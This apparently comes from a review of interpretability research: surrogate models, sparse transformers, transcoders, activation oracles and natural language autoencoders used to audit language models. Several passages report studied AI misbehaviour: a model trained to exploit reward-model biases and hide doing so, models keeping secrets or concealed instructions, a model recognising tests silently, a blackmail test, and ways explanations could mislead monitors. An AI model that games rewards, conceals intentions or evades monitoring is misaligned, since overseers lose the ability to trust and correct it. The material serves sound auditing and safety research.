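Cost is also a problem with agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) uses open models with 2 to 3 billion weights to trace the actions of GPT-4.1 agents without querying GPT-4.1. Suppose an agent cancels a flight booking, and an auditor asks where it got the booking number. The method gives an open model the agent's history and a choice between the real action and an alternative, such as proceeding without that number. It then measures how sensitive the open model's choice is to each word of the history, and gives extra weight to words related to the auditor's question.

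A system built on three open models, with another language model to settle disagreements, picked the same step in the history as a set of human-checked annotations 64.5% of the time. The best competing method, which used a frontier model, did so 60.4% of the time. This shows that the system can find a sensible basis for an action, but not that GPT-4.1 would have acted differently without that step.

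### What small models can predict about large ones

We can sometimes learn about a stronger model from a surrogate that isn't good at the task itself. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained small and large language models on each of ten different training sets and measured their loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct text a higher probability. The large models had 760 million weights, while the small ones had 57 million and took 175 times less computing power to train. Training sets that gave the small model a lower loss generally did the same for the large one.

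This held even on two tasks, HellaSwag and COPA, where small models did no better than guessing. Loss can show improvements that accuracy misses, because accuracy counts only the model's top choice. On a question with four options, a better training set might raise the probability of the right one from 0.20 to 0.24. The model could still choose wrongly, but its loss would fall from 1.61 to 1.43. The relationship was weaker on two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for the smallest models.

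These correlations were measured across training sets, not inputs. They show that a small model can help predict which data will improve a large one, but not which sentence of a prompt will change its answer, because two models could benefit from the same training data and still rely on different sentences. Still, low accuracy alone is no reason to reject a surrogate, though in the Meta study the smallest Qwen model was a poor guide to both predictions and attributions.

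Khaddaj and colleagues came closer to explanation when they estimated how much each training image contributes to a large image classifier's loss. They tested the estimates by retraining the classifier on random subsets of the images and comparing its actual loss with the predicted loss. Estimates from the classifier itself were only weakly correlated with the actual loss (a rank correlation of 0.21), and those from networks up to 1,000 times smaller were nearly as good (at least 0.19).

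In all these experiments, the small and large models learned from the same data. Outsiders can't train a small model on the same data as a closed language model if the developer keeps that data secret.

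## Fitting a transparent network to the original's internal activity

A surrogate fitted only to outputs can match every decision and still misrepresent how the original reaches them. Suppose a lender's network first turns an applicant's payment record into a risk grade, then compares the grade with the size of the loan. A surrogate might go straight from the payment record and loan size to the decision, without computing a grade. Its prediction fidelity could be perfect, but an engineer who studied it might wrongly conclude that the original doesn't compute a grade either.

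Builders with access to the original's activations can aim for a closer match. They freeze the original, record the numbers it computes at each layer, and train a more readable network to reproduce those numbers as well as the final output. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to matching sorting programs. Many programs produce the same ordered list by different steps, but if two also have the same contents in memory after every step, they are probably the same program.

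### Networks with most of their weights set to zero

Nearly all language models are transformers. These alternate between attention sublayers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayers, which process the information at each token separately. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, almost every weight is non-zero, so each neuron has thousands of connections and often takes part in many unrelated tasks.

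In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI with far fewer connections than usual. In the sparsest, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer.

The networks learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then tested them on 20 small tasks with two possible answers each, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of connected parts that can do the task while everything else stays frozen at its average activation. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The sparse networks' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense networks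 that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

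Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. For example, if the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 otherwise, a nested list with two open brackets averages 0.2 after 10 tokens but 0.02 after 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would fail to close long nested lists properly, and it did. Dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake. This is some evidence that the two kinds of network learn similar circuits, although the same mistake can have different causes.

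Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how much of a sparse network people can read without choosing a task first. They disabled one MLP weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for where in a text the weight matters, and tested the rule on fresh text. In the OpenAI network, 15% of the non-zero weights they sampled passed. In their cleanest comparison, between two networks with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse network and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity helps, but most of the sparse network's non-zero weights still have no short description.

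### Bridges to an existing network

These sparse networks were new models, not surrogates for anything. To explain an existing dense network, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one alongside it and connected the two with a "bridge" before every sublayer. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense network's activations into the sparse network's, and a decoder, which translates them back. If h stands for the dense activations at some point and s for the sparse ones, training reduces

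error( encoder(h), s ) + error( decoder(s), h )

added up over all the bridges. The error is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers, scaled by the size of the activations.

A small error could still matter a lot to the layers that follow, so training also uses mixed forward passes. In some passes, the dense network processes the text up to a bridge and the sparse network takes over from there. Others start in the sparse network and finish in the dense one. Training penalises differences between their next-token probabilities and those of the original dense network. A sparse network that did all its work in the first layer would do badly in these passes, because its later layers would contribute nothing when it took over halfway.

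A four-layer transformer has eight sublayers, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide them between the two networks. Training on all the combinations would be ideal, but Gao and colleagues used only those that switch networks only once.

They tested the bridges with two experiments on a four-layer dense network. In each, they picked a channel (one position in the list of activations) from the sparse network's circuit and measured how its value differed between two prompts. They then used the bridge to translate this difference and added the result to the dense network's activations.

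The first channel encoded the type of quotation mark. The prompt contained a string that opened with a double mark, and the researchers pushed the channel towards its value for a single mark. The dense network's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. The second channel marked lines of code that should end in a colon, such as "while True". The same procedure made the dense network more likely to produce a colon after a prompt ending in "return True", which should be followed by a new line, though the effect was weaker.

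Because these experiments changed the original, they are better evidence than matching outputs. But training had already rewarded the decoders for producing activations that the dense network could use, so some effect was likely. The results show that the dense network responds to the translated signal, but not that it computes the signal in the same way as the sparse network. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary, and two channels chosen by hand are a small sample.

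There is also evidence that making a network sparse can change its circuits. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found only about 40–50% overlap between the circuits in GPT-2, an early language model, and those in a version trained further to make its attention sparse. The overlap might be higher with bridges, because they are designed to preserve the original circuits, while this method is designed to reorganise the computation.

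A more immediate obstacle is that sparse networks take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense ones of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues think this inefficiency is fundamental and rule out using their method to interpret a whole frontier model. They suggest instead training a bridged network on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception.

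Their circuits also fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter standard in which a circuit must keep working when the parts outside it take on values from other texts rather than staying at their averages. In early tests, this standard was much harder to meet.

### Replacing part of the original

Anthropic's approach keeps more of the original. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a language model's MLPs but left its attention sublayers in place. The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder, which consists of millions of artificial neurons called features. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training minimises

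Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + a penalty for active features

where y is the output of an original MLP, ŷ is the transcoder's reconstruction, and the sum covers all the layers. The penalty keeps most features inactive on any given token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model at the time, had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

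When the 18-layer replacement model ran on its own, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. The mismatches occur partly because errors accumulate, as each layer receives slightly wrong activations from the layers before it.

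To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error terms. If an original MLP produces 5.0 at some position and the active features add up to 4.2, the error term is 0.8. They also freeze the attention patterns. The corrected replacement model then matches the original exactly on that prompt. These two changes guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

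The researchers can trace how an error term affects later features, but not where the error came from. In one example, a user used scrambled text to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features behind the refusal. Safety researchers often most want to understand unusual prompts like this one.

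Freezing attention hides other steps. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the replacement model showed that a feature had marked option B as correct, but not how Haiku had found the right year.

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computation, but the same transcoder can be used for many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for the 2-billion-weight version of Google's open model Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-weight version.

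### Testing the explanation on the original

A circuit in the replacement model is a hypothesis about the original, and researchers can test it by changing the corresponding activations in the original. For the sum 36 + 59, the replacement model suggested that Haiku works out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along separate paths. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as the hypothesis predicts, and the 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the circuit explains the general pattern better than the exact answers.

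The researchers also tested whether the replacement model could predict how strongly one feature affects another. Over 20 prompts, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablating features in the original model. This is encouraging, although the design of such experiments nearly guarantees that direct effects appear. The harder test is whether changing feature A affects feature B and, through B, feature C.

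Longer chains were less reliable. One layer after a disturbance, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually changed groups of features together and chose the layers where the effect was largest. They often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero had too little effect. The results support a coarse account of a few steps better than a detailed account of the whole computation.

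### Replacement models in 2026

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) took on the easier task of explaining only what changed when further training turned the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B into the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In each layer, they replaced the reasoning model's MLP with the base model's MLP and a small transcoder running in parallel. They trained only the transcoders, using mixed forward passes like those used for OpenAI's bridges.

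The table shows how often each model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's. For the last row, Hu and colleagues retrained the MLPs without requiring them to be readable, which shows roughly the best any method could do with the same training data.

| Model compared with the reasoning model | Different top token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
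| The same, plus transcoders with 0.1 active features per token | 13.6% |
| The same, plus transcoders with 10 active features per token | 9.2% |
| The same, with the MLPs retrained instead | 8.5% |

Hu and colleagues also replaced the first few layers, the last few or just one. The fewer layers they replaced, the closer the output was to the original's, which suggests that later transcoders weren't simply correcting the mistakes of earlier ones.

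They used the surrogate to study why reasoning models so often write words such as "wait". About 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the total, accounted for this behavior. Removing them shortened the surrogate's responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the original also shortened its responses, with a slight loss of accuracy. This result supports the explanation, but the explanation is only partial because the behavior depends largely on computation in the base model, whose MLPs remain opaque.

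Other replacement models also reproduce their originals' outputs fairly well. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion weights matches the original's top choice on 98.7% of tokens. This is far above the 50% in *Circuit Tracing*, but that paper used different prompts and excluded the easy ones. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator, replacing all 32 of its MLPs without error terms. In a visual comparison, the replacement's pictures kept the composition, style and object placement of the original's, and differed mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. However, both comparisons cover only outputs.

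### Circuits that exist only in the surrogate

Olah gives a simple example of a transcoder with a circuit that the original lacks. The original takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. With varied training data, the transcoder learned these same neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, each with 1 in the first three positions and 0 in the rest. The transcoder developed a special feature for this example, because one active feature costs less under the penalty than three. A reader would conclude that the original had memorised the example, when in fact it treats it like any other.

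A transcoder can also leave out steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an account of a one-week research sprint, uses a network that takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1, and returns "true" if a differs from b and c differs from d. The network's first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the activations perfectly on all 16 possible inputs but used no features in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

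The penalty encourages this shortcut because it increases less when an already active feature writes to more layers than when another feature activates later. The researchers found signs of the same problem in real language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders that each wrote to a single layer did not have this imbalance. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits of GPT-2.

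Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, explain why this matters for safety. If researchers search a surrogate for circuits that produce deception and find none, the original may still contain one. A positive finding is easier to check, because researchers can suppress the suspected circuit in the original and see whether the behaviour changes, whereas a negative finding gives them no circuit to suppress.

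Barez and colleagues suggest interchange interventions as one way to test a surrogate. Researchers run the original network on two inputs, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. They then do the same with the surrogate and compare the results. In the example with four inputs, suppose a differs from b in the first run but not in the second, while c differs from d in both. Copying the second run's comparison of a and b into the first changes the original's answer from "true" to "false". The transcoder's answer should stay "true", because the transcoder computes it directly from the inputs. The test would expose a difference that all 16 ordinary inputs miss. Builders could also train a surrogate to respond to such swaps as the original does.

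Olah also tries to fix this by matching the two networks' Jacobians. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. Penalising differences between the tables removed the memorised example from the toy transcoder, though it left some other features slightly distorted. Olah considers these results preliminary.

Results on the same measure are less encouraging for existing transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests six of them on Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion weights. In late layers, a small selection of the original's own neurons matched its Jacobian better than the transcoders did, by 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity. Most of the transcoders' match came from features that closely resembled individual neurons.

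Barez and colleagues also propose looking for a mathematical limit on how far a surrogate's internal computation can differ from the original's at a given reconstruction error. This may be hard, because the circuits in the four-input example differed even though the error was zero on every possible input. A useful limit would have to account for more than reconstruction error, such as how the two networks respond to interventions.

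## Language models trained to describe another model's internal activity

A transcoder splits a network's activity into millions of features, but someone still has to work out what each feature means. An alternative is to train a language model that takes activations as input and describes them in words. This model explains the original but is not a surrogate for it, and the original stays frozen during training.

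A language model turns every token of its prompt into a list of numbers before processing it, and those numbers don't have to come from a word. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholders into the prompt, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The question marks stand for three activations recorded while the original read a film review, which the explainer never sees. At each placeholder, an early layer of the explainer adds the original's activation v to its own activation h:

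h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, v shrinks to length 10 before the addition, so it can't swamp the rest of the prompt. The explainer usually starts as a copy of the original, so the two models' lists have the same number of entries and the entries mean roughly the same things.

### Three ways to train the explainer

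Nobody has a set of correct descriptions of activations to train on, so builders need some other training signal. The main designs differ mostly in which signal they use.

| Design | Input | Training signal | Check on truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | Activations and a question | Questions whose answers the builder already knows | More questions with known answers |
| Predictive Concept Decoder | A few active concepts per token, and a question | The text that comes next, then questions with known answers | Known answers, plus a list of concepts to inspect |
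| Natural Language Autoencoder | One activation | How well a second model can rebuild the activation from the description | The error in the rebuilt activation |

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about an assistant's hidden instructions, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were requests to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations. The prediction tasks need no human labels, so any text can supply more of them. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion weights took 10 hours on one H100 GPU.

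The main tests used models with secrets. In one, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle, trained only on the model before it learned the secret, named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. For models that follow coded instructions and conceal them, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four auditing tasks, though some of those methods were very simple, such as having the model complete a sentence that begins "The secret is". Naming the secret word 21% of the time is also of limited use to an auditor who can't tell which answers are right.

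If the activations reveal enough of the input text, an oracle may also owe part of its success to recovering that text and answering from it, without learning anything about how the original model processed it. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, cite this "text inversion" as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate, and list invented and vague answers as further problems. They changed the training in four ways, but the oracles' abilities improved only marginally.

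In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) limit the information that reaches the explainer. An encoder compares each activation with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and passes on only the 16 that match best. The decoder, a copy of the original model with some extra trainable weights, receives these concepts and a question. Since the encoder doesn't receive the question, it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

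To train the two parts, Huang and colleagues cut web text into passages of 48 tokens. The original model processes the first 32, the encoder compresses its activations on tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder predicts the last 16. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what the original model assumes about a user, such as whether she is married. Gender and age were left out of these questions. On those two attributes, the decoder did about as well as an explainer that received the full activations, provided the web text training had used at least 36 million tokens. Huang and colleagues found that limiting the decoder to the encoder's compressed output reduced performance on some harder tasks.

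A reader can trace the decoder's answer to the concepts behind it. When the original model refused a harmful request, its stated reason was the user's safety, but the decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability, and concepts related to liability were active. The decoder therefore had some basis for its answer, but showing that liability caused the refusal would require suppressing those concepts in the original model. The concepts can be puzzling. When the original model assumed that a user was male, for example, the relevant concepts included the names Jeff and Luis.

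### Descriptions that a second model can turn back into activations

Both of these designs depend on someone choosing the right question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a team at Anthropic avoids this with two models. The verbalizer turns one activation, h, into a few short snippets of text, z. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

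E[ ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖² ]

The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with the smallest errors more likely. The score is R², computed on activations instead of outputs.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some verbalizers began producing garbled text even as their scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. Training on the summaries alone gives an R² of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to 0.6 to 0.8.

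This method is useful when an auditor doesn't know what to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, so the team looked for training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. They found some. The descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 often recognised tests without saying so. Signs of this recognition appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model's own text never mentioned being tested. In ordinary coding sessions, the rate was 4%.

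The team can also test a description by editing it and seeing how the original model's output changes. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often.

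Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the second result as evidence that the description captures a belief. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading, in which the edit adds the idea of a penalty to the activations and the model responds as it would to a prompt that mentioned one. This reading explains the result equally well. The experiment shows that the activation affects the choice of number, but the edit would have the same effect whether it changed a belief or a representation of the instructions.

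The verbalizer produces about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Auditors therefore have to pick which tokens to examine. On a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail someone, a sample of 50 tokens per transcript missed suspicions that the model had written down elsewhere in its response.

### Does a copy of the original explain it better?

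All three designs start from a copy of the original model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether a different model would do as well. Their main experiment trained five models to explain Llama-3.1-8B, including Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times larger, and a copy of the original.

The training data came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features, each with its own direction. A public database has a short description of each feature. A feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might be described as "city names". The explainers learned to produce a feature's description from its direction. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,550 held-out features, on full activations, and on the differences between activations for pairs of prompts.

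A full activation mixes many features and has no reference description, so another language model uses the explainer's description to predict how strongly each token of a text will match the activation. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, multiplied by 100. For held-out features, the table instead gives a language model's rating of how well the description agrees with the reference. "Similarity" compares the explainer's own activations with the original model's on the same text.

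| Explainer | Similarity | Held-out features | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy) | – | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned first | 21% | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | – | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
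| Description of the nearest training feature | – | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained copy, best of five attempts | – | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

On full activations, the copy scored 49.7 and the 70B model at most 33.8. An untrained copy scored 43.3 (last row), probably because its layers already process activations like these. The copy therefore mainly has to learn to describe them in words. The 70B model's own activations are twice as long and arranged differently, so it must first learn how the original represents information. Looking up the nearest feature in the training data worked better than the 70B model.

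Li and colleagues tested this explanation by aligning the two models' activations before training the explainer. They fitted a linear map that brings the original's activation on each text as close as possible to the 70B model's. Starting from this map instead of a random one raised the score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8, which closes 57% of the gap to the copy. It closed 42% of the gap on differences and 83% on held-out features. The similarity was still only 21% after alignment, so a better map might close more of the gap.

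The copy also needed far less training data than Qwen3-8B. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy reached 89% of its final score on full activations, while Qwen3-8B reached 46% of its own final score, which was lower.

Li and colleagues call the copy's advantage "privileged access", but other models can have it too. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and similar training, did as well as the copy. When the original was Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 on held-out features, compared with 43.5 for the copy and 34.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Explainers benefit both from having activations similar to the original's and from being good at following instructions.

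The other two kinds of question are about the effect of an intervention. In activation patching, researchers give the original model a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" and replace some of its activations with those from a prompt about Rome. In input ablation, they remove a hint such as "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question. The explainer has to predict whether the original model's answer changes and what it becomes. The table shows how often it got both right.

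| Question | Original | Copy as explainer | Other model as explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Activation patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Removing the hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Removing the hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

The copy does better in every comparison, but probably not only by reading activations. Li and colleagues also trained copies to predict the results of patching without giving them the patched activation. These copies scored 59.9% for Qwen and 45.2% for Llama, better than the other model did with the activation. The questions about hints include no activations. A copy tends to answer questions as the original does, so it may predict the original's answer partly by working out its own. The clearest evidence that copies read activations better therefore comes from the feature descriptions.

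Training was essential in any case. Before it, Qwen3-8B predicted its own response to a removed hint correctly only 8.9% of the time.

### Similarity and independence

A copy of the original model is good at interpreting the original's activations because the two are similar, but that similarity also makes its descriptions a less independent check. If the original confuses two drugs with similar names, the copy probably does too, and it might describe an activation for either drug with the same word. An unrelated model could tell the drugs apart, but it might not be able to interpret the activation.

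Anthropic audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of the models that score answers during training, and the audited model had learned to exploit many of them and to hide that it was doing so. Auditing agents equipped with a Natural Language Autoencoder could find the root cause of this behavior without seeing the model's training data. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's internal activity sometimes named the Oxford study.

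But the verbalizer had started as a copy of this same model, so its weights also contained information about the study. It could have got the name from the activation, or it could have recognised a related idea there and filled in the rest. This ambiguity hardly matters for finding out what the model has learned, but it matters a great deal for finding out what the model was using at that moment. A verbalizer that had never been trained on the study could only have got the name from the activation, but it might have been unable to express it.

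A copy may also share the original's limits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to describe the trigger, even when simpler statistical methods can detect it in the activations. But a copy that has been trained separately needn't share whatever leads the original to conceal information. Because the verbalizer's reward depends on the reconstruction, it could describe something that the original would deny if asked.

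A practical compromise is to use an explainer trained on an earlier version of the model. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles read the secret-keeping models this way, without having been trained to keep a secret. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, similarly reused autoencoders on lightly retrained versions of the models they were trained on, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. The researchers recovered the secret word from most of the secret-keeping models they tested by having the autoencoders describe the difference between the old and new activations.

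### Concepts that an oracle learns not to report

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model it has to audit can make the oracle perform worse. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to each keep one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained an oracle on each version's activations and compared it with oracles trained on other versions or on the unmodified model.

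The effect was clearest for models that gave hints freely and whose only extra training was on the word game. The second column also counts closely associated words.

| Oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The unmodified model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| The model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on the "leaf" model was therefore bad at finding "leaf", although it could often find "moon". This is probably because traces of the secret word were present throughout its training but rarely helped it answer the training questions, so it learned to ignore them. Bersia and Gaintseva showed that a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to activations, could still find the word inside the oracle, which suppressed it in its middle to late layers.

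Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse all requests for the secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller. The secrets were also deliberately simple. Still, the result means that an oracle's failure to find a problem is weak evidence that none exists, particularly if the oracle was trained on a model that already had the problem. An auditor can plant a known secret to check that an oracle works, but an oracle that finds one secret, such as "moon", may still miss another, such as "leaf".

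### Invented details

The descriptions that Natural Language Autoencoders produce can include false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might name a specific chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and confirm important findings by other methods.

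Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how common invented claims are in the descriptions produced by four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the input text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text.

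Yet the same descriptions contained a lot of real information. Given only the description, another language model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Even false details can be informative. One text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description offered Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but they correctly convey that the text reveals a performer's real name, and even some of its letters, which may be enough to help the reconstructor.

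Lek and colleagues also trained three of their own autoencoders. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful for prediction, but an index combining unsupported claims and bad writing also rose, with a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with the reconstruction score. In Anthropic's experiments on Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Neither study found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful.

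These figures concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. There is no obvious reason to expect greater accuracy from claims about what the original model is planning or suspects, which nobody can check in the same way.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. Autoencoders scale every activation to length 1, and the reconstructor has to give a single answer of length 1. Let μ be the average of all the activations that fit a description. The smallest possible expected error is then

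2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "north or east" leaves two directions whose average has length 0.71, so the error can fall to about 0.59. The description "east or west" also rules out half the possibilities, but the two remaining directions cancel out, so their average is zero and the error stays at 2, the same as with no description.

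An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy version of the activation, and the reconstructor uses the description to remove the noise. If the noisy version points north-east, the description "east or west" is now enough to identify the answer as east. On three models, this method kept most of the gain in usefulness, limited the growth in invented details and produced fewer writing faults. It still doesn't reward truth directly, so it can reward a false but helpful detail.

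### What reconstruction scores leave untested

A successful reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation. Šekrst and Geld point out that a description can do this without correctly explaining what the activation does, much as a library code can lead to the right book without describing its plot.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns this into a short proof. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ any consistent, reversible change to the wording, such as swapping "approve" and "refuse" everywhere. If the reconstructor undoes the swap before reading, then

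R( σ⁻¹( σ( V(h) ) ) ) = R( V(h) )

The reconstructions and the scores based on them are the same as before, but a person reading the new descriptions would believe the opposite about each loan decision. So even the highest reconstruction score can't guarantee that the words mean what a reader thinks they mean.

In practice, training starts from ordinary English, which makes a wholesale swap of word meanings unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two models don't seem to depend on a code hidden in the exact wording. These tests wouldn't necessarily expose a consistent swap, though, because a translation of "refuse" would keep the swapped meaning.

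An autoencoder can also score highly when its descriptions are implausible. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes one whose training started from implausible descriptions, such as saying that a baking recipe is about dogs. According to Denamganaï, it reached an R² of 0.68, close to the 0.70 of a normally trained autoencoder, but judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normally trained one.

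Denamganaï then tested whether the descriptions help someone tell true statements from false ones. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and up to eight rivals that changed one or two claims, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Another language model had to pick the true account, using either the autoencoder's description or the transcript. Its score is the share of rivals ranked below the true account. Since the wording alone can give the answer away, Denamganaï also measured a floor by supplying a description of some other conversation, and reported

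gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

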